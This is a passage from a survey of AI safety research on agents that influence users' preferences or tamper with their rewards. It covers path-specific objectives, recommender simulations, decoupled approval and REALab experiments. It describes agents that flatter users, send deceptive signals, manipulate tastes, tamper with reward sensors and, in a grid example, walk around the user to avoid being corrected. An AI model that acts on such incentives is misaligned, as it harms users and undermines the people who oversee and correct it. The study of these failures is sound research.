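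*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, makes B artificially independent of the action instead, which still requires a probability distribution for B from somewhere. Other researchers had dealt with related problems by changing the training environment. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, proposed context swapping, which trains several learners in parallel and keeps moving them between copies of the environment. A learner that invests in changing its users then leaves the benefits to the next learner. Several other proposals aimed to stop agents from tampering with their own reward functions. Farquhar and colleagues describe all of these as ways of choosing a baseline:

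| Proposal | Delicate state | Value used in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's objective | Any channel to be ignored | Its value after a separate draw from the agent's own choice of actions |
| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the reward | Its value after a separate draw from the agent's own policy |
| Counterfactual reward functions | The reward function | What it would have been under another policy |
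| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model learned beforehand and then held fixed |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | Its present value |
| Context swapping | No explicit division of the state | The state of another copy of the environment |

Context swapping fits least well. The learners eventually return to the same copies, so the incentive weakens but does not disappear. The copies also drift apart, whereas a proper baseline would start from the present state at each decision. The comparison shows that every proposal in the table is safe only if the delicate state is stable, because each one removes an incentive. Their inventors had not stated this assumption.

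### What experiments cannot measure

The score for post B describes a user who sees the post but keeps her opinions. If no such user exists, it is not obvious how to measure the score.

With a single step it is often possible. Suppose post B shifts the opinions of some users but not others. Those it did not shift show how often people with unchanged opinions click on post B. The designers can then weight the click rates by how common each opinion is after post A:

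E[U(B, O(A))] = Σₒ E[U | B, o] · P(o | A)

Pearl proves that this works if the background variables are independent. That condition may fail, because users who resist post B may differ from the rest in other ways that affect their clicks. If post B shifts everyone's opinions, as in the original example, the designers would have to set opinions some other way to fill in the missing number.

With more than one step, even perfect experiments may not be enough to calculate a path-specific effect. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) uses the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia lowers a patient's chance of survival, and it also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well patients would do on AZT if they got only the antibiotics they would have got without it. The calculation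 has to treat pneumonia as affecting survival directly as it would with AZT, but affecting the prescription of antibiotics as it would without AZT. That requires knowing how often the same patient would get pneumonia both with the drug and without it, and no trial can observe one patient in both conditions.

Avin and colleagues call a variable like pneumonia a "recanting witness" because it can take one value along one path and a different value along the other. They prove that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect if an active path leads from the action to some variable, and both an active path and a blocked path lead from that variable to the outcome. If there is no such variable and the background variables are independent, experiments are enough. Experiments can therefore answer the same question about painkillers for AZT's headaches, since in the model headaches affect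 survival only through the painkillers.

An assistant that acts over several steps nearly always has a recanting witness, because its first action changes the robust state, which then affects both later reward and later preferences. The objective should count the effect on reward but not the effect on preferences.

Avin and colleagues' proof uses two models that no experiment can tell apart, and their numbers can be adapted to a feed. After seeing a post, a user either stays for a second session or leaves. Staying shifts her opinions. The feed earns 1 if she stays and her opinions have shifted, and otherwise 0. There are three equally common types of user, and here are two possible populations:

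| | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | Stays only after B | Stays only after A | Stays only after A |
| Population 2 | Stays after either | Stays only after A | Never stays |

In both populations, two-thirds of users stay after post A and one-third stay after post B. When post B is scored with post A as the baseline, the feed earns 1 only from users who stay after post B and whose opinions would have shifted after post A. Only users who would stay after either post meet both conditions. Population 1 has no such users, so post B scores 0. In population 2, it scores one-third. An experimenter could not find out which score is right, even by randomising the posts indefinitely and forcing users to stay or leave.

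*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about indirect effects so that future randomised trials can test them without such comparisons between worlds. It gives the same answers as the older approach except when there is a recanting witness, so it doesn't solve the multi-step case.

In a simulation, the designers wrote the functions and can replay the same random draws. They run it once with the baseline action and record the delicate state, then run it again with the candidate action, keeping the draws and forcing the delicate state to follow the recording. This gives the exact score for the simulated user. How well the score fits a real person depends on the simulation, which is hard to build. The designers have to decide which variables the world contains and how they are connected. They also have to observe the delicate state at least in part,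 which is difficult if it is somebody's beliefs.

The baseline estimate doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive. As long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action, the agent can't raise its score by changing the user's preferences, though a bad estimate can lead to poor recommendations. Errors in the causal graph are more serious, because a missing arrow can hide an incentive, and so can treating a delicate variable as part of the robust state.

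### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A table of preferences gives the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article, and a list of loyalties determines how often each type of user turns up. Small neural networks choose which article to show. Users become more loyal when they click, and they become slightly more interested in any type of article they are shown, whether or not they click.

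The networks learn by ordinary gradient descent to predict what users will click on. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks also replace the worst, a method called population-based training. This selection creates the problem because a network whose earlier recommendations have made its users more predictable now gets more clicks, so it is more likely to be copied. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, adding population-based training made the networks accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further.

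Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may try to win loyal users by serving them well but should not try to change their tastes. They changed only the score that decides which networks get copied, computing it with preferences set to one of three baselines. The fixed baseline used the preferences from the start of the run. The policy baseline simulated how preferences would have developed if the articles had been chosen at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

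All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better. Accuracy did not suffer meaningfully. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the designers wanted, since they had not classed it as delicate. The extra computation added less than 15% to the training time.

Context swapping slowed preference drift at first, but only because moving the networks around slowed their learning. It also kept them from fitting too closely to one set of users, which eventually made them more accurate, and by the end preferences had drifted further than they did without swapping.

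None of the methods stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The simulation is unstable by design, because users always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows users their favourite topics, so its accuracy alone causes drift. The experiment shows that the selection pressure caused part of the drift and that the objective can remove that part. It is weak evidence about real platforms, where nobody knows the rule by which tastes change. Farquhar and colleagues also could not say whether the slower drift was better for users. Unlike in the barging example, they had no oracle to check against, because they did not know what good behaviour towards preferences would be.

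### When influence is the agent's only way to help

The recommender agent could give up its influence over preferences and still earn clicks, but an adviser may not have that option. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games where one player sends a signal and the other acts on it.

In Sahbane and colleagues' war game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend its position or retreat. The opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. An ordinary agent learns to always defend, so the opponent mistakes it for strong when it is weak. The researchers then cut the arrow from the signaller's choice to the opponent's. The signaller's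 choice could then affect only the 1 point for doing what suited its type, so it learned to retreat when weak.

In the other game, the signaller sees a number that the second player has to guess, and it usually earns points when the guess is right. One time in ten, it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. The signaller can affect its score only by influencing the guess. When its objective excludes that path, every policy scores the same, so the signaller learned nothing. It never lied on purpose, but it had no reason to tell the truth.

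Sahbane and colleagues got better results in this game with shielding, a method that checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fail. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. But the check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in a tiny game, and the method had to start from a policy known to be safe.

A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by defining the delicate state more narrowly. An assistant that helps someone choose a medical treatment could treat her values as delicate but leave her knowledge of the treatments in the robust state, so that it still gets credit for informing her. This works only to the extent that her values and knowledge can be separated. If a fact about a treatment also changes what she cares about, the designer must decide which of its effects to count. Farquhar and colleagues regard deciding what is delicate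 as a complicated ethical choice.

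## Judging by current, original or counterfactual preferences

A designer who treats a user's preferences as delicate still has to decide which preferences to score the agent by. They could be the ones she has now, the ones she had when the system was built, the ones she would have had without it, or the ones she ends up with. Depending on the choice, the agent may gain by changing her preferences, by preserving them, or by neither.

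### Scoring the future by today's preferences

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can alter the function that computes their reward, either by rewriting it or by influencing the person who updates it. An ordinary agent's score for each later step t depends on θₜ, which fixes the reward function in force at that step. One remedy replaces θₜ with θₖ, which fixes the reward function in force at time k, when the agent chooses:

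Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ)

The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores the whole prediction by θₖ. It can't raise its score by altering θₖ, because θₖ is fixed before it acts. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the method is easiest to build when the agent knows its reward function and doesn't have to infer it from the rewards it receives.

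When θ stands for a person's preferences, the method is called current-preference evaluation. The assistant that spent four weeks persuading its user to expect less then received 9s for careless work. If the careless weeks deserve 4s by her current standards, that plan scores 4 × 5 + 48 × 4 = 212, well below the 364 for conscientious work.

### An agent that foresees its own change of course

An agent that always scores its plans by its user's current preferences may undo its earlier work if those preferences change, which is called time-inconsistent behaviour. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent crosses the square where the user stands. The agent may therefore push rocks into the goal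 area and, after the correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

How the agent treats its user depends on whether its plans take into account that her preferences can change. Suppose an assistant's user reads novels, and a friend invites her to visit an allotment. The visit would turn her into a gardener. Under her current preferences, the visit is worth 1, a novel next week is worth 5 and a gardening book is worth 0.

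- An assistant that foresees its own change of course knows that it would recommend a gardening book to a gardener. Passing on the invitation therefore scores 1 + 0, and hiding it scores 0 + 5. It hides the invitation.
- An assistant that plans as if it would go on choosing by today's preferences compares 1 + 5 with 0 + 5. It passes on the invitation, and when she comes back a gardener, it recommends the gardening book after all.

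Everitt and colleagues call the assistant that hides the invitation TI-considering and the one that passes it on TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time-inconsistency. In the causal graph of a TI-considering agent, a path runs from its action through the later reward function and its own later choice to an outcome it values today, so the agent has a reason to preserve its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if today's preferences would govern its later choices, so its graph has no such path.

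On the grid, the TI-considering agent walks around the user to avoid correction and collects rocks. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes the reward function so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

A TI-considering agent will protect its reward function from accidental damage, a protection designers may sometimes want, but also from a person who has changed her mind. Designers may get a TI-considering or TI-ignoring agent without having chosen it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that values an action by what the agent will actually do next, tend to be TI-considering. Q-learning, which values an action by the best thing the agent could do next, tends to be TI-ignoring.

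The proof that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its later reward function rests on two assumptions. The reward function must be "private", meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and "state-based", so that the reward it assigns today does not depend on what tomorrow's reward function will be. Both are plausible for a program inside a machine, though Everitt and colleagues warn that they can fail even there. For example, if others can see an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

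A person's own preferences violate both assumptions. First, they affect her behaviour as well as the agent's. Suppose an assistant's score depends on its user's current wish to finish writing her book. If she became a gardener, she would spend her Saturdays at the allotment whatever the assistant did, so it has a reason to stop her from becoming one, even if it ignores how its own behaviour would change with her preferences. Second, people care today about what they will want tomorrow. Evaluating by current preferences stops the agent from gaining by making her a more lenient judge, but it may still gain by changing what she does. A path-specific objective with a fixed baseline removes that incentive too, because it calculates the whole future, including her behaviour, as if her preferences had stayed the same.

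### Frozen and counterfactual preferences

A designer can also judge the agent by the user's original preferences throughout. *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The recommender still has an incentive to show the user posts she would like, but changing her opinions doesn't affect the predictions.

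The model has to predict what the original user would click on, but ordinary click records also include clicks from people whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. That removes the effect of earlier posts but not the effect of the post itself. In the two-post feed, post B offered on its own would still get a click with probability 0.80, but the model should predict 0.45.

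A frozen model also goes out of date. A counterfactual reward function can keep up with some changes because it uses the preferences the person would have had at each time if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. If an agent's task is to maximise whatever reward is written in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write the reward itself. If its task is to maximise the reward that would have been written there if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write a note, but the note provides no information about that reward.

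Everitt and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those for current-reward-function optimisation, an agent that optimises a counterfactual reward function has only one possible reason to influence the actual one, which is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This is usually welcome, since the agent will ask its user what she would have wanted, but it might also question her more forcefully than she would like.

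With counterfactual reward, unlike with current preferences, the agent can prepare for preference changes it foresees. If the user was going to take up gardening anyway, the assistant can start looking for good gardening books. But it may ignore a real change of mind. If the user became a gardener only because of a book the assistant recommended, it will go on recommending novels, since she would still be reading them without that book. A TI-ignoring assistant that follows her current preferences would switch to gardening books.

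### Learning what someone wants without steering the answer

Agents often have to find out what a person wants while they are already acting for her. Armstrong and colleagues ask when an agent can do this without steering the result. Their example is a child who is choosing between two careers and will adopt whichever one a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 to someone who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to someone who wants to be a doctor. The child asks only one parent, and whether the answer counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand:

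- **The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what.** Asking either parent reveals a fact that was true all along. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.
- **Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other.** The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't push the result towards banking. The process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.
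- **The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

Formally, a learning process gives the probability of each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. It is uninfluenceable if it has the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where μ ranges over the ways the world might be. The world determines the right reward function, and the history is only evidence about the world. A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

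Riggable learning can make an agent act badly by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career the child ends up wanting. A child who knows both parents' answers will still ask her, because 10 − 1 points for becoming a banker is more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor. Yet a future banker and a future doctor would both rather have kept the point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice, while an agent with a riggable one always does under some relabelling of the reward functions.

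An agent can have an incentive to change its reward even if the process that determines the reward is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side the agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if that side loses instead. Rewards for a White win and for a Black win are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing at chess is easier than winning.

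Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid version of the career choice. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither gave each career half weight. The agent learned to avoid its parents and go straight to the money. It valued this plan at 4.9, half of the banker's 10 points minus a small penalty for moving. The trip was worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function. An agent with a counterfactual reward function, based on what the mother would have said if asked, went to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. An assistant with the riggable design might likewise avoid asking its user a question because it predicted she would say no.

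A process can be uninfluenceable without involving a counterfactual if the agent treats the person's intended reward function as a hidden fact and everything she says as evidence about it. But Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody observes the intended reward function, so the agent cannot learn from data how her words relate to it. The designers have to specify that relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a sincere correction as uninformative.

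Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the more general drawback that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing the process if it goes wrong. Even this design assumes that the person already has preferences to learn, which may not be true if she forms them as she answers questions about them.

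### Five ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a person's preferences really do change and that nobody can point to a true set underneath. Their model is the dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the possible states of the person, θ
- the actions available to the agent, a
- a rule giving the probabilities of the next s and the next θ, given the current ones and the action
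- a reward function for each θ

An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, has one reward function, but in a DR-MDP different versions of the same person may score the same step differently. When no policy is best for every version the person could become, the case is normatively ambiguous, as in Alice's fast food example.

It may seem that the designer could remove the problem by treating θ as one more part of the state of the world. Carroll and colleagues answer that someone would still have to say which θ judges each step. The obvious choice, θₜ at time t, is only one of several. They compare eight objectives, of which these five differ simply in who does the judging:

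| Objective | Total to maximise, on average | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ) | The person as she is at each step |
| Final | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₙ) | The person as she is after the last step |
| Initial | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀) | The person as she was at the start |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) | The person as she would have been at each step without the agent's influence |
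| Privileged | Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₚ) | A version of her that the designers choose |

Here n is the number of steps, and P₀ gives the probabilities that would hold if the agent did nothing.

Each objective has some merit. The real-time objective lets people judge experiences as they have them, and recommenders that maximise total clicks come close to it. The final objective relies on hindsight, which is often wiser. The initial objective ignores later preference changes, so it seems to offer no reward for causing them. Developers use something like it if they learn a person's preferences once and then train an agent on them for the long term. The natural-shift objective resembles a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, and it allows for ordinary growth. A privileged judge might be the person as she would be if she knew more and thought faster, which is close to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004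 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition".

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if the system then leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Expose him |
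|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob would want the system never to expose him, even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist would want it always to expose him, even if he had gone back to normal. The case is therefore normatively ambiguous. If Bob starts as his ordinary self, the totals over three steps are:

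| Objective | Never expose him | Always expose him |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Natural-shift | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged (ordinary Bob) | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged (conspiracy theorist) | −300 | 300 |

Under the real-time objective, the system exposes Bob despite scoring −100 for the first exposure, because it scores 100 for each later one. It has even more reason to expose him under the final objective, since the converted Bob also approves of his conversion. Over a single step, the system would leave Bob alone under the real-time objective, but under the final objective it would expose him because that scores 100 instead of 10.

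The real-time total is defensible if Bob gains more from being a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one, but the scores show this only if 100 points mean the same to both versions of him. That is as hard to establish as it would be for two different people. Letting ordinary Bob give his objection enough points to outweigh the later gains doesn't help, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response.

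In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person prefers being left alone to being influenced, both before and after her preferences change. Her original self gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and her changed self gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The real-time objective favours a policy that both versions of her oppose, because it treats their scores as comparable and her changed self gives higher ones.

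The initial objective protects ordinary Bob's preferences, but it would also protect a conspiracy theorist's. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, exposing him three times scores 300. If he later stopped being one by chance, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a Bob who has been kept a conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy content. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If its user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if the user would eventually have questioned them.

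The natural-shift objective is meant to prevent lock-in. Without the system, Bob would stop being a conspiracy theorist after one step, so the objective evaluates every step but the first by ordinary Bob's preferences. The best three-step plan exposes him once more, for 100 points, and then leaves him alone, for 10 points at each of the next two steps. But if the system makes a new plan at every step, Bob is still a conspiracy theorist after the last exposure, so the new plan also begins with an exposure, and the system never reaches the steps where it would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues' results for systems that replan confirm this.

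### Derek the poet

Judging by a person's initial preferences can also reward an agent for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt their example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Judged by Derek's initial preferences, the assistant would be rewarded for doing so, even though he would hate being a poet once he became one.

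Under the initial objective, the assistant turns Derek into a poet and keeps him one, because every step is scored by the ambitious Derek's preferences. The Derek who lives as a poet would score each of those steps at −10, but the assistant would do the same even if he scored them at −1,000, because the objective ignores his scores. The natural-shift objective gives the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if the assistant had done nothing.

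Under the real-time objective, which served Bob so badly, the assistant leaves Derek alone. Under the final objective, it encourages him to keep writing until the last step and then stops, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of all the years he spent as a poet.

An assistant that follows Derek's current preferences would encourage him while he is ambitious and stop once he is unhappy. His ambition would then return, and the assistant would encourage him again, much as the agent on the grid pushed rocks into the goal area and out again. Carroll and colleagues observe that the initial objective becomes essentially the same as the TI-ignoring design if the agent replans at every step and treats the person's present self as the initial one.

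Some people would say the assistant was right to help Derek become a poet, since he cared more about poetry than happiness. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as undesirable but acknowledge that readers may disagree with their verdicts.

### Direct incentives and unavoidable trade-offs

Defenders of current-preference evaluation can reply that its purpose is to remove direct incentives, not to prevent what happened to Derek. His assistant had no direct incentive to change his preferences, and his unhappiness was a side effect of getting him what he wanted. The assistant would have received the same score if it had made him a poet without making him hate poetry.

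Carroll and colleagues accept this distinction but define incentives more broadly. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person, even as a side effect. Derek's assistant has an incentive in this sense but no control incentive. A designer can rely on the assistant not to look for ways to make Derek dislike poetry, but Derek may still stop liking it. Whether that is good enough depends on stability, which Carroll and colleagues doubt many real settings have.

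Besides the five objectives above, the comparison includes counting only the next step, forbidding all influence, and allowing only policies that every version of the person likes at least as much as inaction. Each of the eight either permits influence that looks wrong in some example or is so cautious that the agent can often do nothing useful.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such choices should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. Carroll and colleagues consider this an advance, but point out that someone would have to choose the weights, and that a person who reconsidered them at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

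Carroll and colleagues also give a version of Bob's case in which the influence seems more welcome. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has some energy she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her two selves give the same scores as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Someone who thinks that the system should leave Bob alone and that the trainer should nudge Diana therefore needs a rule based on more than the scores and how each person changes.

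## Decoupled approval

When an assistant learns from ratings, its user normally rates what it has just done. If it has just flattered her, she rates the flattery, which also affects how generously she rates. Under decoupled approval, she instead rates a second action, which the assistant draws independently of the one it takes. Flattery may still make her more generous, but the assistant credits the higher rating to whichever action it asked about.

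Uesato and colleagues published the method in 2020. It combines earlier work on learning from distorted rewards with a proposal to have people approve actions instead of outcomes.

### Approving actions instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. He does not search for outcomes that Hugh would like, so at chess he plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

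Hugh rarely has to give these ratings, because Arthur mostly predicts them. Arthur chooses the action he expects Hugh to approve of, so Christiano argues that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgement. Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent with a goal of its own. Careless ratings from Hugh would make Arthur behave carelessly, but Arthur would not energetically pursue the wrong thing.

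Arthur still has to learn what Hugh approves of. If he learns from ratings that Hugh gives after each action, an action that puts Hugh in a generous mood will look like one that Hugh approves of. *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a later essay by Christiano on Arbital, describes a procedure that avoids this. The system carries out most of its proposed actions without review, but a second learner may occasionally challenge one. A person then scores the challenged proposal, and the system makes a new proposal instead of acting on the old one. An action's effects on the world therefore can't raise its score. But the person still has to read the proposal, and Christiano worries that a capable system could find proposals that undermine her judgement just by being read.

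### Learning from a distorted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when it stands in the shower and then shows the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from the readings alone whether the sensor is broken or standing in the shower really deserves that reward.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can solve the problem of corrupted rewards without some assumption about how rewards get distorted. Every possible world has a counterpart that produces the same observed rewards but reverses the true rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

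An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can fail to learn the true reward even if only a few states distort it. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other evidence contradicts a distorted reading. Everitt and colleagues call such a state "self-aggrandising". Their remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about a state while it is in another one, for example from stories or from a person's careful evaluation. If at most q states distort the readings, a majority vote among more than 2q reports from different states is enough to establish a reward, as is one report from a state known to be safe.

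### Answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle also separates what an AI system is scored on from what it influences, because the oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tested the design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if the public saw it.

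In one example, a company would make a profit of 6 if no forecast were published. Publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, which makes the forecast wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, so an oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would do best by giving that answer. The counterfactual oracle instead learns to forecast 6. During training, its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not.

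The oracle's design restricts what people can ask. A machine must be able to check the answer later, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. People also can't ask a second oracle the same question after the first answer is hidden. The first oracle would predict this, so its answer would describe a world in which people had acted on the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) changes the design so that answers go unread only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

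### The algorithm

An assistant's work usually has no later fact to check it against, so Uesato and colleagues use a person's opinion. They write δ(s, k) for the approval she would truly give to action k in state s. The action she is asked about is the query. In the version of their algorithm that adjusts the policy π directly, each round goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the current state s.
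2. It draws an action a from its policy, and independently draws a query k from the same policy.
3. It takes action a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. The user gives her approval of k. The agent receives a score d, which may differ from her true approval because of something about s′.
5. The agent changes its policy's parameters θ by α d ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the step size. The higher the score, the more this raises the probability of k.

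If the agent always asked about the action it took, the method would be ordinary approval training. In decoupled approval, the action it takes and the action it asks about may match by chance, since the method only requires the agent to draw them independently. The update ignores all later scores because the user's approval is supposed to account for an action's long-term consequences.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with having a person score each proposed action before the agent takes it. An action can't affect a score already given, but the person would have to be present at every step. With decoupled approval's independent queries, the person can answer later.

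### Why a generous mood cancels out

Suppose an assistant can help its user or flatter her. Her true approval is 1 for helping and 0 for flattery, but flattery puts her in a good mood that adds 10 to her next score, whatever the query. Uesato and colleagues use the same numbers in an example. The assistant starts by choosing each action half the time, and its policy has one parameter, the log odds of helping. ∇ log π is then 0.5 for helping and −0.5 for flattery, so a positive update makes helping more likely.

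Under ordinary training on approval, helping produces an update of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and flattery produces 10 × (−0.5) = −5, leaving out the step size. The average is −2.25, so the assistant learns to flatter. With decoupling, there are four equally likely cases:

| Action taken | Query | Score received | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | 1 | 0.5 |
| Help | Flatter | 0 | 0 |
| Flatter | Help | 11 | 5.5 |
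| Flatter | Flatter | 10 | −5 |

The average is now 0.25, the same as if flattery had no effect on her mood, because the extra 10 points go to helping as often as to flattery.

The general proof assumes that the score is d = δ(s, k) + c(s′), where the distortion c depends on the state that the action led to but not on the query. The average update, again without the step size, is then

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

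The distortion can be averaged separately because the query is independent of the action and therefore of s′. The last factor is always zero because the query probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. This leaves only the first term, the average update from undistorted approval.

The cancellation holds only on average. Individual updates in the table range from −5 to 5.5 around an average of 0.25, so a large distortion can make learning slow and erratic. Decoupling also doesn't penalise flattery for changing the user's mood. The assistant learns to help in this example because the user truly prefers help.

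Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the approval for each action and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. Drawing the action and the query independently is not enough here, because whenever flattery has the highest estimate, the assistant both flatters and asks about flattery more often. Over the whole of training, flattery therefore receives most of the inflated scores. Making larger updates for queries that the agent was less likely to ask corrects this.

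Each method ran 100 times on the two-action problem with random starting estimates. Q-learning favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 runs without it, and none with ordinary approval. The policy-gradient version succeeded in 95 runs. In the other five, it started out so likely to choose the wrong action that it explored too little to recover.

### The Unlock Door experiment

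*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) simulates a three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks represents the agent's score. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one falsifies the next score, and moving the other falsifies every later score as well. The blocks stand for a person who gives feedback, and moving them stands for changing her preferences or what she reports.

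In the Unlock Door task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent received ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
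|---|---|---|
| Standard, on reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, on reward that cannot be falsified | 6% | 14.8 |

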